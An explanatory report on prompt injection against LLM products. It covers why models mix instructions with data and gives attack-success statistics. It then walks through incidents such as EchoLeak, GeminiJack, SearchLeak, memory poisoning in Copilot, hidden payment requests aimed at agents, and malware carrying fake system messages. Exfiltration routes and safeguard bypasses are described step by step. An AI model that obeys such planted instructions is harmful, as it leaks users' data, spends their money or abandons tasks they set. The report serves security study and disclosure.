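# Security incidents involving large language models: code execution, prompt injection and phishing

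## How does prompt injection take control of a system?

A large language model (LLM) reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A developer who builds a product around a model, known as an LLM application, writes standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt. The product's software puts these before the user's message and any emails, web pages or files the task requires. Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. Prompt injection is text in the context that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or the user. The attacker only needs to get this text into the context, which does not require breaking into the system.

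### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

Developers label the parts of the context with special markers, which show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and which text came back from a tool (a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email or fetches a page). But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model processes them like the rest. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the labels as conventions that a model learns to follow in training but can later fail to follow. It cites Ye and colleagues, who trace prompt injection to role confusion, in which models infer where a passage came from by how it sounds. A model may therefore give a paragraph on a web page the authority of a system prompt if it reads like one.

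Programmers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that the comparison misleads them. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A carelessly designed program pastes the visitor's entry into the text of a query and sends it all to the database. If the entry contains characters that close the name field and open a new command, the database runs that command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the query with an empty slot, the database works out the query's structure, and the name goes into the slot afterwards. The name can no longer change the structure, so if an attacker types a command, the database searches for a customer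 with that name.

A language model receives its instructions and data together, and its only operation is to predict the next token from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to approve the application, and the line enters the context with the same status as the recruiter's request. Developers can tag the CV as data, or train the model to give less weight to commands inside it. According to David C, these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

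Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because people want assistants to act on what other people write. For example, a user who asks an assistant to deal with a plumber's email expects it to send the boiler photograph the plumber asked for. The plumber's request is data but also, in a sense, an instruction, so the assistant has to judge whether the user would want it carried out, which a database never has to do.

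### The steps of an attack

An agent is a product in which the model chooses its own next step and acts through tools. If an agent has access to someone's mailbox, an attacker can send that person an email containing instructions, perhaps in white type on a white background. When the user asks for a summary of new messages, the agent calls its mail tool, and the attacker's text enters the context as part of the result. If the model follows the instructions, it continues the text with a request to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. This request is only structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software reads the request, checks that it comes from a session in which the user has logged in, and sends the invoices.

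Every component outside the model has worked as designed. The mail server correctly identified the user, who does have the right to forward invoices. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate powers tricks it into using them. Authorisation fails first, since the system carries out an action for a person with no right to it. The further damage depends on the tool. Forwarding invoices compromises confidentiality, because information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. Altering a record compromises integrity, which requires that data and systems change only in legitimate ways. Deleting the mailbox compromises availability, because the user can no longer get at the mail. Authorisation, confidentiality, integrity and availability are four security properties that an attack can break.

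*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios of this kind, built at Google DeepMind to test models. In one, the user wants to book a chemistry lesson, and the model has tools for tutoring as well as unrelated tools for tracking health. The model makes the right tutoring calls in the right order, and the last call returns a confirmation that contains the injected text. If the model resists the injection, it reports the booking to the user, but if it is hijacked, it calls the health tool and records a blood pressure and heart rate chosen by the attacker.

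A model can detect that something is odd and comply anyway. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants detected that the document was peculiar, and both solved the extra problem. This research demonstration was harmless, but it compromised the integrity of the task because whoever wrote the file, rather than the person who set the task, decided part of the work.

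### Direct, indirect and remembered injections

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the conversation. The victim is usually the developer, whose rules the model ignores or reveals. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, without taking part in the conversation. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as carriers. The victim is then more often the user, who has only asked for help with a document.

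A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce something its safety training taught it to refuse, such as instructions for violence. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, while Kurakin and colleagues treat the two as different problems, because in a jailbreak the user is the adversary. Separating them makes it easier to see who is attacking whom. A model could refuse every harmful request and still forward invoices that a stranger chose, because forwarding an invoice is not in itself harmful.

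Injected instructions can also outlast the conversation in which they arrive. Many assistants save notes about their users and load them into later contexts. If injected text gets the model to save an instruction as a note, the product loads it into every later session and treats it as its own. In a research demonstration in early 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger compromised the integrity of the notes stored by Google's Gemini. He hid instructions in a document, and they took effect only when the user next interacted with Gemini. Google rated the risk as low, reasoning that the attack needed the user's participation and that Gemini announces changes to its memory.

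### From a private report to Bing Chat

In the first known report, made privately in May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble told OpenAI about the flaw, which he called "command injection". The same month, a Twitter user publicly wondered whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the words "prompt injection". The idea spread that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. The programmer Simon Willison wrote up the examples and popularized the name, which came from the analogy with SQL injection that the NCSC now warns against.

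A few months later, in February 2023, Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, Liu told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and asked what was at the beginning of the document. The answer included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney. Another student confirmed the text by posing as an OpenAI developer. Both attacks were direct injections against a live service, and they breached confidentiality but leaked only Microsoft's own list of rules.

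That month Kai Greshake and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, which showed that an attacker outside the conversation could steer Bing Chat and code-completion tools by planting instructions in content the model retrieves. The paper named this indirect prompt injection. Although these were research demonstrations, they changed the problem, because a user who attacks a chatbot mostly embarrasses its maker, but a stranger who attacks it through a web page can reach the user's data.

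Extracting system prompts has become routine. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 31 of the 36 commercial applications attacked were vulnerable, with ten vendors confirming the flaws. They also cite a later survey of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT, 92.2% of which were open to extraction, and public collections of the real system prompts of more than 30 AI products. A leaked prompt does little harm if it sets only a tone of voice and some rules, but some developers have put passwords and access keys in theirs.

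### How often current models give way

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues then measured how well models keep such a secret. They tested all 363 distinct text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. An attempt counted as successful only if a reply contained an exact copy of the code.

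The agent got the code from 296 models. Another 17 could not be tested, mostly because they did not handle text or were no longer available, so the success rate among those that answered was 86%. The most productive requests asked for a routine language task, such as translating or simplifying a text that contained a secret, without asking for the secret itself. A request for a French translation was enough for 116 models, but it came first in the queue, so the count does not show that French works better than other languages.

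Fifty models did not reveal the code. Most were recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their resistance looks real, because about 2,700 further conversations produced only one more capture after the easier targets had revealed the code. Resistance did not rise steadily with each release, since GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code but GPT-5 did not. The test also does not show that any of these models would reveal a real password, since a model may be less likely to reveal a string that the prompt describes as a password.

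Success rates for indirect injection vary just as much. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October with more than 21,000 undefended runs, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when a mechanical check was used. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of cases against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The last figure is weak evidence of resistance to injection, because a small model may fail to carry out an attacker's task simply because it fails at many tasks.

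Developers report lower attack success rates for their own models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. According to OpenAI's figures of 7 October 2026, relayed in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. That is about one failure in 10,000 compared with one in 35, although the two tests may not be equally hard. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. From the same card, Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. A commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, records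 a further improvement against indirect injection.

Comparing such figures across companies is risky even when an outside firm runs the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested one model with an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan replayed 85 real sequences of agent actions on the model, stopped each at the point where outside text enters, and inserted an injection that Shade had written. But Shade had trained against Claude models, so its attacks may work less well on other models and make them look safer than they are. A model can also behave strangely in a replay because it did not take the earlier steps itself.

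### More attempts and better attackers

Each of these rates depends on how many times the attacker can try, and an attacker using email can try many times with little effort. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, the chance is 63% after a hundred attempts and 95% after three hundred.

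*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested repeated attempts on a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that they were nearly independent. The attack succeeded at least once in 86.1% of cases after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. Sending one identical prompt ten times succeeded less often, in 93.6% of cases. The sample was small and the model far weaker than any a company would now trust with a mailbox, so the useful finding is how the chance of success grows with repeated attempts, and the percentages are a poor guide to larger models.

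An attacker who changes the injected text after each failure does much better than one who repeats it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker who could revise the wording over up to 64 attempts. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the adaptive attacker on 31% to 95%. The ranking of the agents also changed. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against fixed injections, at 0.49% compared with 2.05% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it failed on 65% of tasks against the adaptive attacker, while Sonnet 5 failed on 31%.

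The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when the goal was only to influence the agent's answer, and on 8% when it was to make the agent change something in an application.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the skill of the attacker. For each of their 100 scenarios, they used sixteen AI agents in teams of two. The agents wrote candidate injections, saw how the target responded, and shared notes and their best results. A candidate received partial credit if it got the target to call the right tool with the wrong values, so the agents could improve on candidates that nearly worked. In total, the agents could test 320 candidates per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted the attack.

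| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tests | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 tests | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tests | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tests | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
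| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have appeared invulnerable if the experiment had used only the three weaker attackers. The last two columns also allow a rough check on whether later attempts succeeded as often as early ones. If the success rate were constant, the results at 150 tests would predict that Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon would resist every attack in 8%, 10% and 74% of scenarios at 320 tests. The actual figures were 6%, 10% and 66%. Later attempts were therefore about as effective as early ones, and perhaps more effective against Gemini 4 Argon, though 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

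According to Kurakin and colleagues, Argon stood out as an attacker partly because its wording aroused less suspicion and partly because it was good at making the unwanted tool call look like a step that the user's task required. It also learned from one target scenario to the next. When Argon's agents started with no saved strategies but could save those that worked, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks in 5% of scenarios within 150 tests. When no strategies were saved, it resisted them in 35%.

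These numbers come from tests under harsh conditions, with the filters that Google puts around Gemini switched off. The team chose harmless goals to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, not whether it recognises a crime. The results also show that a model can resist one form of injection and still be vulnerable to another. Gemini 3.6 Flash was among the fifty models that kept the secret code from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the OpenRouter study, but it lost control of its tool calls in 85% of scenarios when the same DeepSeek model attacked it in the Google experiment.

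### Whether training can solve it

David C considers current language models "inherently confusable". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. On this view, developers can make attacks rarer and limit the damage, but if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system should perhaps not use a language model.

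The argument for training models to resist prompt injection is that attacks are succeeding less often. Fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest, where people compete to hijack agents, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Earlier work by Wallace and colleagues found that training a model on conflicting instructions makes it better at putting the developer's instructions first. If the success rate of attacks keeps falling, the lack of a hard boundary might come to matter little.

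Defences against prompt injection face attackers who study them. Kurakin and colleagues expect attacks to improve along with the models that write them, and their table allows a crude test of this by showing how well each Gemini model resists attacks written by itself. Resistance at 150 tests rises from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 82%, 73% and 87% for its successors. Training improved resistance greatly once, and since then defence has only roughly kept pace with attack. Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, but they do count against assuming that a low rate of successful attacks today will stay low when the attacker has next year's model.

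How much that matters depends on what attackers can do outside the laboratory. Someone who plants text in a web page usually gets no signal that an attempt partly worked, and may never learn why it failed. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that the failed tool calls they leave behind give defenders something to detect. But an attacker can often rehearse on a private copy of the same product. The Google tests used harmless goals, and a model that would record a false heart rate might still refuse to steal a password, in which case the measured rates would overstate the danger. However, Kurakin and colleagues point out that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks, and together amount to ransomware.

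The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. Kurakin's team works for a company that trains its models against injection, and it too concludes that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. A falling attack success rate cannot settle the argument about architecture, because both sides expect training to lower it. An architecture that kept instructions and data apart, as a parameterised query does, would settle the argument, provided the model could still act on the plumber's email. David C worries about what happens until then. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases, and safe defaults became common only after a decade of breaches.

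## What has prompt injection been used to do?

Security researchers carried out the most damaging known prompt injection attacks. They have repeatedly made Microsoft's and Google's office assistants leak emails and files, then told the companies how they did it. The attacks that businesses and criminals have tried on real people have been less serious so far, such as planted product recommendations and a scam that charges an AI agent three dollars. In nearly all of these cases, the AI system first follows instructions from someone who isn't authorised to give them, and then leaks data or gives a false answer.

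### EchoLeak, an attack by unopened email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. Only an organisation's staff can prompt it, and it can read whatever the employee using it can read, including email, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches these sources for relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. Because Copilot also searches the employee's mailbox, the passages it retrieves can come from messages sent by strangers.

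In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could get internal data out of Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, though the email has no effect until the victim uses Copilot as usual and a search brings it into the context.

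The email first got past a classifier, a program that Microsoft ran on incoming content to catch injected instructions, because it read like a request to a colleague and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train, since an injection can use almost any topic, tone or language, and good collections of real ones are scarce.

Next, Copilot's search had to find the email. Aim made the email long, with sections on common staff questions such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each section. The team was partly guessing, because Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's search engine, but in the team's tests, questions on various topics retrieved the email.

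The instructions then directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Copilot stopped outsiders from asking it questions, but it put an outsider's text beside internal documents and let the model apply the outsider's instructions to them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another example of the confused deputy. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) places the authorisation failure slightly earlier, though both accounts put it before any data left. The paper matches each step of the attack to standard security controls and finds a breach of least privilege (the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs) when the search pulls an outside email into the internal context.

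Copilot could not send email by itself, so Aim used Copilot's answer to get the data out. Whoever runs a web server sees the full address in every request, so an address can carry data to them. The instructions made Copilot write an address on the attacker's server that contained the secret. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link in Markdown, the simple notation that chat programs use for formatting, and Aim used one of those. A link sends nothing until someone clicks it, so Aim had Copilot use the address as the source of an image, which a browser loads automatically.

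The browser also enforced a content security policy, Microsoft's list of the sites from which the page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address that a request contained. The browser sent Teams a request, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the secret. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to a stranger's site.

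Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but it followed an instruction in the email not to name that email, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most. Ravia describes the result as a compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but the attack changed no stored data, and after authorisation, the property that failed was confidentiality.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. In June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (its number in the public catalogue of software flaws), with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. EchoLeak was therefore a research demonstration, though against a product in daily use.

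The main novelty of the attack Aim reported was that the victim didn't have to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, in which a phishing email made it search the inbox and hide what it found, as invisible characters, in a link that the victim then had to click. Willison (2025) called Aim's findings an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", meaning a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out.

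Stolen data can leave without passing through the victim's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a research demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might not appear in the user's browser or their company's monitoring.

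### GeminiJack, Reprompt and SearchLeak

Noma Security found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and named it GeminiJack. The attacker planted hidden instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives the example of an attacker who shares a document about budgets, without triggering a notification, and waits for any employee to ask Gemini for the company's budgets. Gemini answers correctly, but it also searches for something the attacker has specified, such as documents containing the word "salary", and puts the results into the address of an image, which the browser loads.

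According to Ravia, GeminiJack let the attacker choose what to look for across every source the company had connected, whereas EchoLeak took the most sensitive item from whatever was already in Copilot's context. Noma's researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, explained that a company chooses these sources in advance and the system can then access them for every query. The system did not limit that access to what the employee had asked for, so authorisation failed first, and then confidentiality.

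GeminiJack was also a research demonstration, with no known victims. Google confirmed Noma's description to SecurityWeek, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google fully separated Vertex AI Search, the search service involved, from Gemini Enterprise. That sounds like a deeper change than improving a filter. But in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma's Sasi Levi notes that Google has not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot judge how much the change prevents.

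Attackers can also inject a prompt through a link, without planting a document. Many assistants accept a question as part of the web address that opens them, so a link can fill in the prompt and run it. In *Reprompt*, an attack found by the security company Varonis, one click on a link to Microsoft's genuine site made Copilot Personal, the consumer version, carry out an attacker's instructions in a session where the user had already logged in. Even a model that always distinguished instructions from data would have treated these as the user's, because the software entered them as the user's prompt.

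Copilot had a safeguard against sending personal data to outside addresses, but it covered only the first request. When Varonis researchers tested the flaw by having Copilot make the same request twice, the safeguard removed a secret phrase the first time and let it through the second. The attacker's server could also answer each request with the next instruction, so inspecting the link would not reveal what the attacker would take. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by mid-January 2026.

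Varonis said at the time that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft's enterprise customers, but by June it had found SearchLeak, which did affect them. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how a link to the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot made the assistant search the victim's mail and write what it found into an image address. Microsoft converted such output to harmless plain text only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and so requested the image first. The page's content security policy would still have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetched any address it was given.

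In Taler's example, the stolen text is an email subject line containing a security code of the kind used for the second step of a login. Taler points out that the attack needed all three flaws, and that two of them are old kinds of web vulnerability. SearchLeak sent the stolen data out through Bing, as EchoLeak had through Teams. Microsoft had blocked the Teams route but not the Bing one, though Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Aim published in 2025. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers at the beginning of June 2026, and ThreatCluster reports no observed use by attackers.

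### Instructions that persist in memory

A victim of SearchLeak has to click a new link each time the attacker wants something. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Embrace The Red's write-up of a conference talk, describes how Johann Rehberger, who had planted instructions in Gemini's memory in 2025, removed that limit in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Rehberger first found a way to get data out through a feature that displays small web pages inside the chat. The feature blocked ordinary images but loaded fonts, which a browser also fetches from a web address. Users normally had to switch to the preview themselves, but Copilot opened it for them when the injected text included a request to do so. In one demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed only a greeting, and Copilot found a particular email and sent its contents to Rehberger's server.

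The second part was Copilot's memory, which Microsoft had switched on by default. A document could make Copilot record that its user was 102 years old and preferred answers in Mandarin, and Copilot then answered English questions in Mandarin. It could also make Copilot delete notes, which an attacker might do to remove evidence or to be a nuisance. The only sign was a small notice that the memory had changed. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, such changes left no entry in the company's audit log.

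Rehberger then combined the two. A user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot gave a normal one and asked whether it had been helpful. Any reply triggered an instruction hidden in the biography, and Copilot saved a new note. From then on, whenever the user mentioned a password in any conversation, Copilot opened a preview whose font address contained the password.

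The order of failures is clearest in this case. Authorisation failed first, because a document could write to the user's memory without permission. Integrity failed next, because the memory then held a false note. Confidentiality failed last, perhaps days later, when the user typed a password. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which reproduces the official assessment of CVE-2026-24299, lists a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The assessment may cover only the leak, since Rehberger had filed five separate reports. The same record lists the flaw as not exploited.

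Microsoft fixed the memory attacks in December 2025. Rehberger suspects that the fix was mostly more training and more blocking of suspicious content, which is weaker than a rule that no document may write to memory. Varonis reported another attack of this kind, CoSnitch, in which Copilot summarised a web page correctly while saving the page's hidden instructions to its memory. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* dates CoSnitch's discovery to the same month as Microsoft's fix.

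The table gives the time that vendors took to fix six of these leaks.

| Leak | Product | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with invisible text | Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Gemini Enterprise | May or June 2025 | November 2025 |
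| Copirate 365 (the leak through fonts) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Microsoft Copilot | December 2025 | August 2026 |

Customers could do little during those months. Ravia believes that no setting or user caution would have stopped EchoLeak. It is also hard to be sure that nobody else found the same flaws. Microsoft could look for traces of EchoLeak on its own servers, but a company whose staff used Deep Research might have had no record of a ShadowLeak attack. Companies also could not use the audit log to find out whether a document had altered Copilot's memory.

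### Companies that plant recommendations

The largest known set of attempts against real users was made for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, through the same kind of link that Reprompt used. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Some of the links arrived by email.

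Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses. The businesses worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts not only asked for trust but also tried to store a whole advertisement, with product features, in the assistant's memory. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

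These were attacks in the wild, since the companies aimed them at real people who had not agreed to them. The visitor clicked to get a summary, without agreeing to a lasting change to the assistant's memory. Authorisation therefore fails when the assistant saves a note on the company's behalf, and integrity fails later if the note changes an answer. A planted note could also help attackers unconnected to the company. Many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as reliable might treat strangers' comments there the same way.

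How much harm followed is unknown. Microsoft counted attempts, and found that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its most alarming example is a fictional finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted note. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Users can also review their assistant's saved notes and delete any they do not recognise.

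### Web pages that ask agents for money

Criminals have tried the same approach on agents that can pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that poses as documentation for a Python package, a piece of reusable code. The attacker filled the site with search terms so that it would rank highly when programmers or their agents looked for help. The attacker also placed text outside the visible area of the page, describing an error that the agent can supposedly fix by buying a three-dollar licence key. The offer is repeated in the page's metadata, the structured description that websites provide for search engines, which an agent may trust more than ordinary text. The key can be bought by card or with the cryptocurrency ether, and anyone who pays in ether gets a fake key.

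Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and ran it on this site in an isolated environment, using 26 different models. Four made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama. Zscaler describes its results as evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but the test involved no real money and the agent had no spending limit. No victim of the real campaign is known. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the 0.0012 ether the page requests, so they probably came from other schemes.

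Amit Banker, a director of security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that sums of one to five dollars may be intended to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the limits people set for their agents. If so, a spending limit caps each loss but does little to prevent it. Authorisation fails first here too, because the user asked for help with code and never agreed to buy anything. An agent that asked before each payment would let the user decide. The user might still be tricked, though, because the page shows human visitors the same payment options.

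The second site that Zscaler found imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contains hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. Zscaler again tested an agent with 26 models, asking it which addresses were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake site when given the real one for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other source.

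The false verdict is a failure of integrity, but it is less clear whether authorisation failed first. The site's metadata also falsely names the real DeBank as its publisher. A model that relies on this has been deceived, much like a person who trusts a forged letterhead, and has carried out its user's request but got the answer wrong. Authorisation fails only if the model ranks the site first because it followed an instruction in the hidden text.

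### Malware written to mislead its analysts

Security firms increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware now contains text for those models to read. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses one such program, which steals browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores passwords, and gives its operator remote control of the Mac. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

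The file also contains 38 fake system messages reporting expired sessions, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. Their format imitates one that an analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the file it is examining. A model that treats them as real may stop or refuse to continue, as if its session had broken down. Some of the messages warn of injection attacks, apparently to make a cautious model abandon the analysis.

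If the messages stop an analyst's tool by convincing it that the disk is full, they first compromise its integrity, because it is acting on false information about its own state. They do not have to make the tool exceed its authority, since the analyst would presumably want it to stop if the disk really were full. They then compromise availability, because the analyst no longer gets an analysis. The theft of passwords from the infected computer uses ordinary malware techniques and does not depend on the messages.

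SentinelLABS does not report any case in which the messages stopped an analysis. It examined the file without running it and does not identify any victims. Apple had added a detection rule by early June 2026, but the rule recognises only that exact file. The idea is older than macOS.Gaslight. In 2025 Check Point described a Windows program that contained a direct instruction to AI tools, and leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware included a string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it. macOS.Gaslight is new in how much fake evidence it presents, whereas earlier malware used a single block of text.

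### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

An attacker can also make an agent act on the attacker's behalf without injecting any text. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model operate web pages. Users can start its nine preset tasks, including one that reads their Gmail, with a click on Anthropic's website. In 2026, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security found that another extension could start these tasks by simulating the click.

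Browsers label each click as either real or generated by a program. In Manifold's test, the browser labelled the simulated click as untrusted, but the Claude extension never checked the label. A malicious extension with permission to run on Anthropic's website could therefore start any of the nine tasks, though, as IT-Branschen notes, it could not write its own instructions for Claude. According to The Hacker News (2026), the user still had to approve the task by default before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task would have run without requesting approval.

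Authentication failed first because the extension did not establish who had clicked, so it authorised a task that the user had not requested. Confidentiality would fail next if Claude then read the mail and exposed it. The failures follow the same order in EchoLeak. In the extension attack, however, training the model against prompt injection would not help, because the model receives a genuine preset task with nothing suspicious in the wording.

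The flaw is also much easier to fix. The extension only has to reject clicks labelled untrusted, which Manifold says takes one line of code. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. TechRadar reports that the vulnerable code remained unchanged through eight updates, up to the version of 7 July. According to OffSeq's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious extensions trigger AI actions* (2026), Anthropic was tracking the flaw in mid-July as part of a broader issue. Manifold's work was a research demonstration, with no known victims.

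## How does an LLM application come to run an attacker's code?

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini could only misuse the assistants' own abilities, such as searching mail, writing links and saving notes. An attacker can do much more with an application that can run programs. Remote code execution means running code of one's choice on someone else's computer over a network. The code has the permissions of the program that started it, so on a developer's laptop it can usually do whatever the developer can.

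Code execution therefore puts all four security properties at risk. Authorisation has already failed when the computer runs a stranger's command. That command can then breach confidentiality by copying files, integrity by altering them, and availability by deleting them or shutting down the service. It can also collect passwords and access keys stored on the machine, which the attacker can use on other systems even if those systems have no flaws.

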